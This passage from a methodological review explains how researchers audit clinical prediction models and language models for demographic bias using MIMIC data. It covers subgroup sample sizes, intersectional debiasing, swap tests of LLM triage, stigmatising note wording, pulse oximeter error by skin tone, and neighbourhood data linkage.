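| 80% and 50% | 36 | 4 | 22 | 8 |

All eight groups in the bottom row are white or "other". None of the Black, Asian or Hispanic groups had enough deaths to reliably reveal even a 30-point gap. An audit that tests all 30 groups should also use a stricter significance level, which would roughly double the numbers needed.

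Researchers can test the model on every patient by dividing the patients into five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been the test set. The test results would then cover about 25 deaths among Black women with other insurance instead of five. An audit could still reliably detect a gap for these women only if it were at least about 28 points, even when comparing them with a very large group.

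How finely to split patients depends on how common the outcome is. Detailed race groups are reasonable in a study of emergency admissions, because nearly half of visits end in one. If Korean patients had the average outcome rates, their 774 visits would include about 350 admissions but only 23 returns within 72 hours. For deaths in intensive care, most combinations of race, sex and insurance are too small to assess sensitivity, and an audit is more likely to find a problem in false positives.

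Large image collections are less limited. In the MIMIC chest X-rays, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compares women over 80 with women aged 18 to 40, using more than 25,000 cases from each group. The rates at which the model wrongly reported no abnormality differed by about 20 percentage points. With groups this large, chance cannot plausibly explain the gap, though the groups differ mainly in age.

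Merging groups to get larger numbers is sometimes sensible, but the merged patients should have something in common that matters to the study. For example, Spanish-speaking patients from several countries might form a useful group in a study of interpreters. Patients recorded as "Other" rarely have such a trait in common.

### Correcting models for intersectional groups

Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and marginal debiasing in prediction models for emergency admissions*, tested whether a model should be corrected for race and sex separately or for their combinations. They used 160,016 visits from MIMIC-IV's emergency data and 22,222 from Boston Children's Hospital. The MIMIC-IV visits show why combinations could matter:

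| Group | Visits by women | Women admitted | Visits by men | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50,174 | 36% | 45,435 | 42% |
| Black | 27,486 | 11% | 14,458 | 18% |
| Hispanic | 10,262 | 10% | 5,795 | 20% |
| Asian | 3,595 | 29% | 2,384 | 43% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 257 | 27% | 170 | 48% |

The difference in admission rates between men and women is about 6 percentage points for white patients and 14 for Asian patients. These rates don't account for age or illness, and they depend heavily on which visits a study includes. Coggan and colleagues, who used more than twice as many visits from the same department, found that 27% of Black patients' visits led to admission, compared with 14% in Lett and colleagues' figures. Lett and colleagues put patients of unknown race into "other", but their MIMIC-IV counts don't include this category, so they seem to have left those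 patients out.

The children's hospital recorded race and Hispanic ethnicity separately, which MIMIC-IV doesn't do. Staff admitted 19% of Hispanic children recorded as white but only 10% of Hispanic children whose race was "other", a difference that a single field would hide. The separate fields also produced some tiny groups, such as non-Hispanic American Indian girls, who had five visits and one admission in total.

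Lett and colleagues tested two correction methods. The first reweights patients during training to reduce differences in false negative rates while keeping the model accurate. The second adjusts the finished predictions to improve calibration. Its two main settings are the minimum calibration error it corrects and the minimum group size it considers.

If the method excludes groups that make up less than 10% of visits, only white women, white men and Black women qualify in the MIMIC-IV data. Lowering the limit to 1% adds every other group except American Indian men and women, who qualify only at 0.1%.

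Correcting for combinations made the most difference when the settings allowed small groups to count. However, when Lett and colleagues set both limits very low, the corrections worked for the patients used to make them but did not fully carry over to new patients, because the method was partly fitting chance patterns in small groups. For one type of model, calibration in intersectional groups could get worse.

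The corrections had little effect on overall performance. Correcting for combinations lowered AUROC by no more than 0.01 at either hospital, although AUPRC at the children's hospital fell from 0.67 to 0.64 when the correction aimed to equalise false negatives. These overall scores mostly reflect the largest groups, so they don't show whether the smallest ones benefited.

Al Noman and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Yoon and Kwak, who found that correcting a MIMIC-IV mortality model for race or sex alone can affect its fairness on the other.

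### Sharing information between groups

Instead of treating each small group separately, researchers can use results from the other groups to improve its estimate. The simplest methods pull each group's result towards the average, and pull small groups furthest. One version, empirical Bayes, is among the methods compared by Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*:

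$$\text{adjusted rate} = \text{average} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\text{observed rate} - \text{average})$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true rates across groups, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance that chance adds to one group's observed rate. Suppose the average sensitivity is 80%, close to the figure in Al Noman and colleagues' study, and true sensitivities typically differ from it by about 10 points. Then $\tau^2 = 0.01$, and for a group with $n$ deaths, $\sigma^2$ is about $0.16/n$.

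| Group | Deaths | Observed | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women, other insurance | 5 | 40% | 70% |
| Black women, Medicare | 18 | 94% | 88% |
| White men, Medicare | 101 | 78% | 78% |

The gap between the two groups of Black women shrinks from 54 points to about 17. The smaller gap is probably closer to the truth, but it depends on the assumed 10 points. If the model really detected only 40% of deaths among Black women with other insurance, the adjustment would hide a serious failure. An audit that uses this method should therefore also publish the observed rates and counts.

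Herlihy and colleagues' own method pulls each group's estimated rate towards the rates of similar groups as well as the overall average. It estimates each rate as a baseline plus separate effects for race, age and sex, and an extra effect for their exact combination. It can also include medical differences, such as the number of earlier hospital stays. A penalty keeps each effect at zero unless the data support it. The method returns the observed rates if there is no penalty, and gives every group the same rate if the penalty is very large. The researchers choose the penalty size that best predicts results for patients held back from the calculation.

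They tested the method on a model that predicts readmission for patients with diabetes at 130 US hospitals. They treated results from 73,988 admissions as the true values, then repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 and tried to estimate those values from each sample. In the sample they describe, almost half of the 32 combinations of race, age and sex had fewer than 25 patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80.

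The new method and the simpler averaging methods were all much more accurate than the observed rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The new method also made confidence intervals up to 20% narrower, and they still contained the true value about as often as they should. A rival method gave even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

*SureMap* (2024) extends this approach to several organisations that use the same model. Each tests the model on its own data and can improve its estimates with summary statistics from the others or from the developer. This could suit hospitals that buy the same model but each have few patients from some groups.

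Herlihy and colleagues also show how to test whether an intersectional group has a problem beyond those of the broader groups it belongs to. If a model works worse for Black women, for example, the researcher first fits separate effects for race and sex, then checks whether adding effects for their combinations explains the results significantly better. If it doesn't, the problem may be the sum of a racial gap and a gap between men and women. Small samples also limit this test. In the diabetes data, Herlihy and colleagues detected no differences in false negative rates between groups, which they attribute to a lack of data rather than to the model working equally well for everyone.

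## Experiments that change a patient's stated identity

A hospital that plans to use a language model for triage needs to know whether the model would answer differently if the same patient were of another race or sex. Comparing real patients can't settle this because they differ in too many other ways, but an attribute-swap test changes only the stated identity.

### How a swap test works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's advice on admitting patients depends on their sex. The test has five steps:

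1. Choose a real or invented case, such as "58-year-old man with chest tightness. He has diabetes. Heart rate 96."
2. Remove the identity cues, here "man" and "he".
3. Insert a stated identity, so that one version begins "Patient: man" and the other "Patient: woman".
4. Keep the rest of the text, the question and the model's settings the same, and run each version several times.
5. Compare the answers to the two versions, and do the same for many other cases.

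This table gives invented results for 1,000 cases, using one answer to each version:

| | Woman's version: admit | Woman's version: send home |
|---|---|---|
| Man's version: admit | 420 | 80 |
| Man's version: send home | 40 | 460 |

The answer changed in 120 cases, a *flip rate* of 12%. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because a language model's output is usually partly random. So the researcher also needs to know how often the answer changes when the model is given the same text again.

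Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran 16 invented cases ten times each to measure how often a model's decisions differ between identical runs. Their main model's decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons, and the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. Turning off random sampling stopped the variation in three of the four models they ran on their own machines, but a model they accessed online still varied.

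They also show that a flip rate is a poor measure of bias. For one case, write $p_m$ and $p_w$ for the chances that the model admits the man and the woman. Two runs of the man's version disagree with probability $2p_m(1-p_m)$, and likewise for the woman's. The expected flip rate is

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{2p_m(1-p_m) + 2p_w(1-p_w)}{2} + (p_m-p_w)^2$$

If a model admits a patient 60% of the time when described as a man and 50% of the time when described as a woman, random variation alone gives a flip rate of 49%, and the ten-point difference raises it to only 50%. A flip rate no higher than the random rate is therefore weak evidence of fairness.

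The direction of the changes is more informative. In the invented results, the model admitted only the man in 80 cases and only the woman in 40. If sex had no effect, each changed case would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. This count can still miss bias if the model favours men in some kinds of case and women in others.

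Any change to the text may also affect a model's answer. *Compared to What?* (2026) repeated an older test in which GPT-2 Large, an early language model, had seemed to show racial bias in decisions about pain relief. The model's answers were generally more sensitive to the non-demographic changes used for comparison than to changes of race and gender.

This is a particular concern when researchers compare a version that states an identity with one that doesn't. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared ten models' triage scores for real children's emergency cases with and without one added detail, such as race, insurance or housing. One model changed its score in 16.0% of comparisons, and a version they had trained further on triage cases did so in 5.3%. They had told the models to ignore such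 details and turned off random sampling, but some changes could still be reactions to the extra sentence rather than to the detail it states. Comparing the "Black" version directly with the "white" version would avoid this problem.

### Swapped identities and real patients

Subgroup comparisons and swap tests answer different questions:

| | Subgroup comparison | Swap test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the model work equally well for each group's real patients? | Does the stated identity change the answer? |
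| Compares | Different patients | Versions of the same case |
| Needs accurate recorded race | Yes | No |
| Needs the patient's true outcome | Yes, to measure errors | No |

A model that ignores race could pass a swap test and still work worse for Black patients, for example because their notes contain less detail. A model could also be equally accurate for Black patients and others while changing its answers when the stated race changes, if its mistakes balance out.

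Zhou, Di Eugenio and Cheng compared real patients in *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare* (2024). They gave three language models notes from MIMIC-IV and asked whether each patient would die within a year or return to hospital within 90 days. They tested 500 notes for each task, chosen so that outcome rates were roughly equal across groups. They removed the discharge instructions because these could reveal the answer, for instance by mentioning a hospice.

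The table shows how much less often each model predicted a good outcome for Black patients than for white patients, in percentage points. The researchers tested each model with and without the patient's demographics.

| Model | Death, not told | Death, told | Readmission, not told | Readmission, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 11.5 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 12.2 |
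| Llama 3 8B | 8.3 | 17.6 | 9.3 | 26.7 |

All three models predicted worse outcomes for Black patients, but many of the gaps could be due to chance. Even if the 500 patients had been half Black and half white, a gap of less than about nine points would not be statistically significant. The Black patients may also have had different illnesses from the white patients.

The change between columns is closer to a swap test because the notes stayed the same. Llama 3's readmission gap almost tripled when the researchers stated the demographics, which suggests that the model was reacting to them. However, its accuracy on this task was 53% without the demographics and 55% with them, barely better than a coin toss.

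### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

The best-known swap test is a study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an article from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and no further tests more often for those described as low-income. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+.

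*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier, smaller version of the study, explains the method in more detail. It tested nine models on 500 cases written by another model, and two physicians checked 200 of the cases. Each case had one version with no stated identity and 23 versions with one. The models answered four questions about each version: how urgent the case was, which tests the patient needed, what level of care the patient needed, and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

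These are some of the largest changes in a model's average score compared with the version that stated no identity:

| Question | Stated identity | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health assessment | Homeless | GPT-4o | +73% |
| Mental health assessment | Transgender man | GPT-4o | +41% |
| Mental health assessment | Bisexual | Qwen-2-72B | +36% |
| Mental health assessment | Arab | Phi-3.5-mini | −8% |
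| Level of care | Homeless | Phi-3.5-mini | +14% |
| Further tests | High income | Qwen-2-72B | +7% |
| Urgency | Black | Llama-3.1-70B | +3% |

Race had a small effect on urgency in this version of the study. The largest effects were on mental health assessments and involved housing, gender identity and sexual orientation. MIMIC-IV does not record these attributes, so a subgroup audit of its patients could not have found these effects.

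Some of these differences could be reasonable. A doctor might admit a homeless patient because the patient has nowhere to recover, but being bisexual is no reason for a mental health assessment. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend listing in advance which differences would be medically defensible for each identity and decision.

Random variation affects this study less because it compares averages over hundreds of cases, in which most random changes cancel out. Its models are a bigger limitation, because much newer ones have replaced those that Omar and colleagues used for the earlier version in September 2024. UCSF CODEX reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases in the published study, so the instructions a hospital gives a model also matter.

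### Triage tests on MIMIC-IV cases

Two 2026 studies ran swap tests on cases from MIMIC-IV's emergency department data. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 versions of each case, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. After dropping cases with too little data, they had 190 cases, or 2,280 versions. They asked seven models for a triage score from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

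Scores differed significantly by race in five models and by sex in three. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant differences. The largest gap the researchers highlight was in GPT-4o mini, which gave Native Hawaiian women an average score of 2.38 and white men 3.05. The paper concludes that white men had the lowest priority in every model, but its table shows this in only three of the seven, and in one of those they tied with Asian men.

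Several models gave some minority patients higher priority for the same symptoms. By contrast, Coggan and colleagues found that Black patients seen by nurses at the same hospital had lower odds of an urgent score than matched white patients. A model's bias can therefore differ from the bias in a hospital's records. Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training might have caused the models' bias, but they didn't test this.

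In *EQUITRIAGE*, a much larger test, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,346 pairs of cases from MIMIC-IV's triage data, changing the patient's gender and first name, and gave them to five models. Flip rates ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1 Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron 3 Super.

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the most biased against women, although Nemotron had the most flips. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent score about twice as often as it did the man (2.15 to 1), and for Gemini 3 Flash the ratio was 1.34 to 1. Nemotron's flips were split almost evenly, with slightly more of them giving the man the less urgent score. The other two models were also close to even.

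Young and Matthews decided in advance to count a flip rate above 5% as more than random variation. That limit is too low for some models, since Bellibatlu and colleagues measured random flip rates of up to 23.7%. It is high enough for Gemini 3 Flash, which changed 0.4% of its answers when the text stayed the same and 11.7% when the identity changed.

DeepSeek's results also show why a swap test can find a problem that a subgroup audit would miss. Young and Matthews compared the model's scores with the hospital's actual admissions and found nearly equal calibration for men and women, with a gap of 0.013.

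Removing name, age and gender from the cases cut Gemini's flip rate to 0.5%, as expected, because the two versions of a case are then almost identical. The more useful finding is that removing these details lowered Gemini's agreement with the nurses' scores by only 2.3%.

Asking models to reason step by step was a less reliable remedy. It raised the flip rate in four of the five models Young and Matthews tested and lowered agreement with nurses in all five. In Lee and colleagues' study, it removed the significant racial differences in two Claude models but not in two GPT models.

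### A model trained on MIMIC-III notes

ClinicalBERT is an older kind of language model that predicts missing words and was trained on notes from MIMIC-III. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) tested which words the model associates with patients of different races and genders. Soetan took 98 sentences from MIMIC-III, inserted one of eight combinations of race and gender into each, and measured the probability the model assigned to certain words. For example, a test sentence might describe a "Black male patient" who "requested" or "declined" something.

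The model assigned lower probabilities to "requested", "agreed" and "declined" for Black men and women than for white men. Soetan interprets this as a tendency to describe Black patients as passive.

The model's predictions often reverse the pattern in the notes. "Refused" appears about 15 times per 10,000 words in Black patients' notes and 8 times in white patients' notes, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men. Of 32 significant differences in the model's predictions, 21 were in the opposite direction to those in the notes. Soetan concludes that the bias comes mainly from the model rather than from its training data.

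That conclusion goes too far, because ClinicalBERT started from a model already trained on other text, and its associations could come from that text. The paper's statistics are also inconsistent, with 32 significant results in one place and 17 in another. The paper reports that all 17 survived a correction for multiple tests, but some are so close to the significance threshold that they could survive only if nearly every test was significant. The results for "requested" and "agreed" are much stronger, but they measure the probability of a word, which is very different from a decision about treatment.

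### Why the swap is never clean

Changing a patient's stated race leaves other signs of race in the notes. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed words such as "African-American" and "Caucasian" from nursing notes for 28,032 Black and white patients in MIMIC-III. Their best model still predicted the patients' race with an AUROC of 0.83, and reached 0.78 on notes from a New York hospital. They also showed such notes to 42 physicians, who could not accurately identify the patients' race.

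Some of the clues to a patient's race were medical, such as sickle cell disease and diabetes, which are more common in Black patients. Others may reflect how staff examined or described patients. Mentions of bruising, redness and paleness were strong signs that a patient was white, perhaps because staff were less likely to notice these on darker skin. In one example, adding "Loving and caring" to a sentence about a patient's mother changed a model's prediction from Black to white.

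A swap test on such notes can therefore miss bias. If a researcher relabels a white patient as Black, the rest of the note still contains clues that resemble a white patient's record. A model that responds more to those clues than to the label may barely change its answer. Adam and colleagues showed in a simulation that models trained on notes without explicit mentions of race can still reproduce biased treatment decisions. Removing every clue isn't practical, because many are facts a doctor needs.

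The tone of a note can affect a model's answers too. For *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, then replaced up to 21 phrases with wording that expressed doubt, blame or contempt. For example, they changed "still has 10/10 pain" to say that the patient was "insisting" on that score. All nine models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tended to recommend less intensive care after reading the stigmatising versions. A single stigmatising sentence was enough to shift decisions, and expressions of doubt had the largest effect on treatment.

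The wording had a much larger effect than the patient's race, gender, age or name, though the comparison is somewhat uneven because many of the notes contained several stigmatising phrases. Some of the phrases also changed the facts. A patient who "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" in the neutral note "frequently overuses" it in the stigmatising one, and a doctor might reasonably respond to that difference.

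Still, the result exposes a serious weakness in swap tests. Adam and colleagues cite research showing that staff use stigmatising language more often about Black patients. If a model recommends less care because of that language, Black patients are worse off, but a swap test would not detect this because it keeps the wording the same in both versions. Researchers need to vary the wording as well as the identity to detect it.

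A new identity can also make a case medically unlikely. A man can't have a complicated pregnancy, so Young and Matthews excluded obstetric cases and left another 22 sex-linked cases unpaired. Huang and colleagues described all their sickle cell patients as Black for a similar reason. In less obvious cases, a changed answer could reflect real differences in risk. For example, a doctor may order a pregnancy test before scanning a young woman but not a young man.

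Models may also exaggerate the link between a disease and a demographic group. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, asked o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to write 36,000 cases covering 18 conditions. The share of Black patients exceeded the real US share by a median of 44 percentage points in o3-mini's cases and 31 points in DeepSeek-R1's. These models may therefore rate a disease such as sarcoidosis as less likely in a white patient than a doctor would. If changing the patient's stated race to white changes a model's answer, it's hard to tell whether the model treats white patients differently or rates the diagnosis as less likely.

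Researchers can also change a patient's identity in the model's internal representations instead of in the text. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, located where three open models represent a patient's gender and altered it there, which changed predictions such as the risk of depression. The representation of race was more spread out and harder to alter. This method requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can't use it on most commercial models.

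A test that compares only answers can miss bias in the explanations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model may give the same answer for two patients but add an assumption about one patient's lifestyle or willingness to take medication, and that this assumption could influence a doctor who reads it.

### Practical limits of testing on MIMIC notes

Researchers have to decide how to handle the blanks that de-identification leaves in the notes. Soetan used only sentences without blanks. Young and Matthews invented first names to match each patient's race and gender, which made the cases more natural but affected the results. When they changed gender without changing the name, Gemini 3 Flash no longer gave less urgent scores to women more often than to men. DeepSeek still did, but the ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.57.

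Missing text is a bigger problem for tests that change a patient's stated housing or income. MIMIC-IV's notes lack their social history sections, so an inserted line such as "Patient is homeless" may be the only social information in the note and stand out more than it would in a complete one. The line can also contradict the rest of the note, such as a plan to send the patient home with a spouse.

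PhysioNet's data rules limit which models researchers can test on MIMIC. *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) suggested Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, with human review of the data turned off. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 through that service and ran Llama 3 on their own machines. PhysioNet's current guidance, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), endorses no outside service and warns that even a promise of "zero data retention" may be insufficient, because a service may still log or temporarily store the data.

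Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by using a small demonstration dataset that anyone can download, so their swap test had only 190 usable cases. They used real MIMIC-IV records for the rest of their study, but only with models on their university's secure system. Sharing test cases is also difficult, because PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) require researchers to treat anything they derive from MIMIC as sensitive and to share it only on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the original data. This rule presumably covers notes with swapped identities.

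A model may also have seen the notes during training. Adam and colleagues avoided ClinicalBERT for this reason, whereas Soetan tested it on sentences from the collection of notes it was trained on. Commercial models are harder to check because their developers rarely publish their training data. MIMIC's full notes are supposed to be available only under an access agreement, but the demonstration data that Lee and colleagues used are openly available online, so they are more likely to be in a model's training data.

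If a model has memorized the original case, it may repeat the real patient's triage score for the version with the original identity and generate a new score for the others. Any difference caused by this memorization would look like bias. A hospital testing a model before using it can avoid this problem by running the swap test on its own recent notes, which the model's developer has never had access to.

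## Adding attributes the hospital record lacks

In a swap test, researchers can give a patient any income, housing status or gender identity, but to compare real patients they need the actual values. MIMIC-IV has no field for any of these attributes or for skin tone. Researchers can use a recorded attribute as a proxy, add data about the area where the patient lives, or search the clinical notes. A hospital knows its patients' names, so it can also link their records to answers they gave the US Census Bureau.

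### Insurance as a proxy for income

Most adults under 65 on Medicaid have low incomes, but many poor patients have other insurance. Older people are listed under Medicare, as are some younger people who are too disabled to work, and some low-paid workers have a private plan through an employer. Some poor people qualify for Medicaid but never enrol, and some immigrants don't qualify.

In 2014, during the years MIMIC-IV covers, Massachusetts extended Medicaid to most adults under 65 with incomes up to 138% of the federal poverty level. A low-paid worker could therefore join the Medicaid group between two admissions without becoming poorer.

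Suppose 250 of 1,000 patients are poor. The hospital lists 120 of them under Medicaid, 90 under Medicare, and 40 under private insurance or none. It also lists 30 of the other 750 patients under Medicaid. So 80% of Medicaid patients are poor, and 85% of the remaining patients are not. If the labelling errors are random, a true 10-point gap between poor patients and others would appear as a gap of about 6.5 points between Medicaid patients and the rest.

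That calculation assumes that poor patients on Medicaid are typical of all poor patients, which is unlikely. Most of the 130 missed patients are on Medicare, so they are mainly old or disabled. If a model works worst for poor people in their eighties, comparing Medicaid patients with everyone else will largely miss the problem. Limiting the comparison to patients under 65 makes the proxy more accurate but excludes older patients.

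### Race as a proxy for skin tone

A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a finger, estimates oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin in a patient's blood that is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the skin. Haemoglobin absorbs the two kinds of light differently depending on whether it carries oxygen, so the device can calculate saturation from the light that gets through.

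Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* describes experiments on live pigs in which pigment made red-light absorption less sensitive to changes in oxygen. The oximeter's reading may therefore fall too little when a patient with dark skin loses oxygen. An arterial blood gas test avoids this problem because it measures oxygen in a blood sample.

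*Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 2021) compares the two measurements in 87,971 hospital encounters. It pairs the first blood gas test in each encounter with the closest oximeter reading from the five minutes before it. The eICU database supplied 44% of the encounters, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV 7%, and two Georgia health systems the rest. The table shows how often patients had *hidden hypoxaemia*, meaning a true saturation below 88% despite an oximeter reading of 88% or more.

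| Oximeter reading | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88–92% | 22.8% | 26.1% | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| 93–96% | 6.5% | 10.9% | 6.6% | 6.8% |
| 97–100% | 2.7% | 4.3% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| All of these readings | 4.9% | 6.9% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

The gap between Black and white patients matters most at readings of 93% to 96%, which may not worry a doctor. For Asian patients in that range, the paper's text gives 10.9% but its table gives 6.8%, which fits the patient counts much better. Asian patients had the same overall rate as white patients.

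Patients with hidden hypoxaemia died in hospital more often. Among white patients, 26.1% of those with it died, compared with 15.0% of those without it. Among Black patients, the figures were 20.6% and 14.7%. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the undetected low oxygen may have harmed these patients, or that severe illness may have caused both the wrong readings and the deaths.

Other studies have found similar racial gaps. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review, found errors related to ethnicity in 17 of 18 studies of past records. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* found hidden hypoxaemia in 13.0% of white, 18.3% of Black and 20.9% of Hispanic COVID-19 patients. These rates are probably higher partly because patients had nearly nine pairs of measurements each, which gave more chances to find an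 error.

In *Bias in vital signs*, models predicted patients' ethnicity with an AUROC of 0.72 when they used oximeter readings with heart and breathing rates, but only 0.60 when they used arterial measurements instead. This suggests that the oximeter adds information about ethnicity that isn't in the patient's blood oxygen.

There is strong evidence that oximeters work less well for some racial groups, but race is a worse guide to the effect of skin tone, because people in the same racial group can have very different skin tones. If the error depends on pigment, grouping light-skinned and dark-skinned patients together will usually make the effect look smaller.

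Race is also related to things other than skin tone. Wong and colleagues' data didn't include the brand of oximeter. If the Georgia hospitals, which treat many Black patients, used less accurate devices than the eICU hospitals, the pooled data could show a racial gap even if pigment had no effect. Staff also did a blood gas test in 5.6% of encounters with white patients but only 2.8% of those with Black patients. Nobody knows how often the untested patients had hidden hypoxaemia, so the gap among all patients could be larger or smaller than the gap among tested patients.

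Researchers can't add skin tone to MIMIC-IV. Hospitals don't routinely measure or record it, according to *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites*. The most objective method uses a spectrophotometer to measure the light that skin reflects. *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* notes that this can't be done retrospectively. Asking staff to judge skin tone by eye is easier but less reliable. *Seeing Skin Tone Differently* reports that the common Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors first used to set doses of ultraviolet light, is less accurate than instruments, especially for darker skin.

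### Datasets that measure skin tone

Some newer studies measure skin tone at the bedside. *Skin tone and clinical dataset from a prospective trial* (Hao, Matos and colleagues, 2026) describes ENCoDE, a dataset of 128 patients at Duke University Hospital. Staff measured skin at 16 places on each patient's body with printed colour scales, a colorimeter, two spectrophotometers and phone cameras. The team linked the measurements to hospital records and released the linked data on PhysioNet.

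ENCoDE, with 57 Black and 56 white patients, is too small to measure how often oximeters miss low oxygen. At Wong and colleagues' overall rates, only about four Black and three white patients would have hidden hypoxaemia at their first test. The dataset also has few patients with the darkest skin. It is more useful for checking how well race, a colour scale or a phone photograph matches an instrument's measurement of skin colour.

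*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* reports a much larger study of five fingertip oximeter models, tested on 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units. The researchers measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer and compared 11,018 oximeter readings with blood samples. Because they knew both the device and the skin tone, they could examine the effect of each, which users of MIMIC-IV can't do. All five models read too high when the patient's true oxygen level was low. Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit*, designed a similar comparison of three oximeters in Brazil.

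Race is still the right attribute for testing whether Black patients get worse readings than white patients, but researchers studying the cause and manufacturers trying to correct the device need data on skin tone.

### Adding neighbourhood data to MIMIC-IV

*Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction* (Yang, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) links MIMIC-IV to three public databases with area statistics on income, education, housing, transport and access to care. MIMIC-IV's public files don't include addresses, so the researchers evidently had access to the patients' zip codes.

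The researchers started with patients who had Massachusetts zip codes and used a federal file to match each zip code to larger or smaller areas. A zip code can cross a boundary, so they treated the share of its homes in each area as the chance that the patient lived there. For example, if 70% of a zip code's homes were in one county, they gave a patient with that zip code a 70% chance of living there. They then added the area's statistics from the year closest to the patient's admission.

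The paper is inconsistent about the size of these areas. According to the text, the team used only county data, to make patients harder to identify. But according to a table, two of the three databases supplied data on census tracts, which typically have about 4,000 residents. County data can hide large differences between neighbourhoods, since Massachusetts has only 14 counties and Boston's county has both very rich and very poor neighbourhoods. For the third database, which is county-level in both the text and the table, the linked file has only 56 distinct sets of values.

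Yang and colleagues tested the linked data on 42,665 adults in intensive care who had stayed in hospital for at least three days. They predicted death in hospital, unplanned readmission within 30 days, and death within a year of discharge. Models that used only area data were weak, with an average AUROC below 0.60 for every outcome. Adding area data to hospital records didn't improve AUROC, but sometimes changed other measures:

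| Outcome and measure | Hospital records only | With area data |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, calibration error | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Death in hospital, false positive rate | 9% | 4% |
| Readmission, calibration error | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Readmission, false positive rate | 35% | 27% |

Calibration error, the average difference between predicted and actual risk, fell when the models used area data, but so did sensitivity for both outcomes. The models ranked patients no better than before and flagged fewer of them. Only 6% of patients had a readmission, so the original average error of 0.39 means that the original predictions were far too high. Lowering every predicted risk could have produced much the same result without any area data.

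The paper also concludes that area data can make models fairer for some groups, but its evidence that the data helps any particular group is weak. The comparisons cover all patients with diabetes and four subgroups: Black patients, women, patients over 75 and patients who didn't speak English. Of the 405 comparisons in the published table, 19 show significant improvements and 14 show significant deteriorations. Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results at the 5% significance level. For Black patients, there were seven significant improvements and seven significant deteriorations.

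One possible reason for these results is that patients of a single Boston hospital live in areas that are too similar. To check this, Yang and colleagues repeated the readmission test on 13,324 patients from All of Us, the national research programme, with and without seven area statistics. AUROC was 0.60 in both cases. The statistics described three-digit zip code areas, which are large, so more detailed data might still help.

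### Audits by neighbourhood

Area data may be more useful for defining the groups in an audit than for making predictions. Yang and colleagues found that their readmission model raised more false alarms for patients from areas with low incomes, more public transport commuters or more adults who hadn't finished high school. They suggest that patients without cars may have trouble getting care, but they didn't test this. Differences in readmission rates could also produce this pattern, as Chouldechova's equation shows.

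Moukheiber, Moukheiber and colleagues (2025), in *Unmasking Societal Biases in Respiratory Support for ICU Patients*, used the linked data to audit two models for patients on ventilators. The first predicts whether a patient will need ventilation for more than 14 days. The second predicts successful weaning, meaning that the patient survives for seven days after the breathing tube comes out and doesn't need it again. The best version of each had an AUROC of about 0.78.

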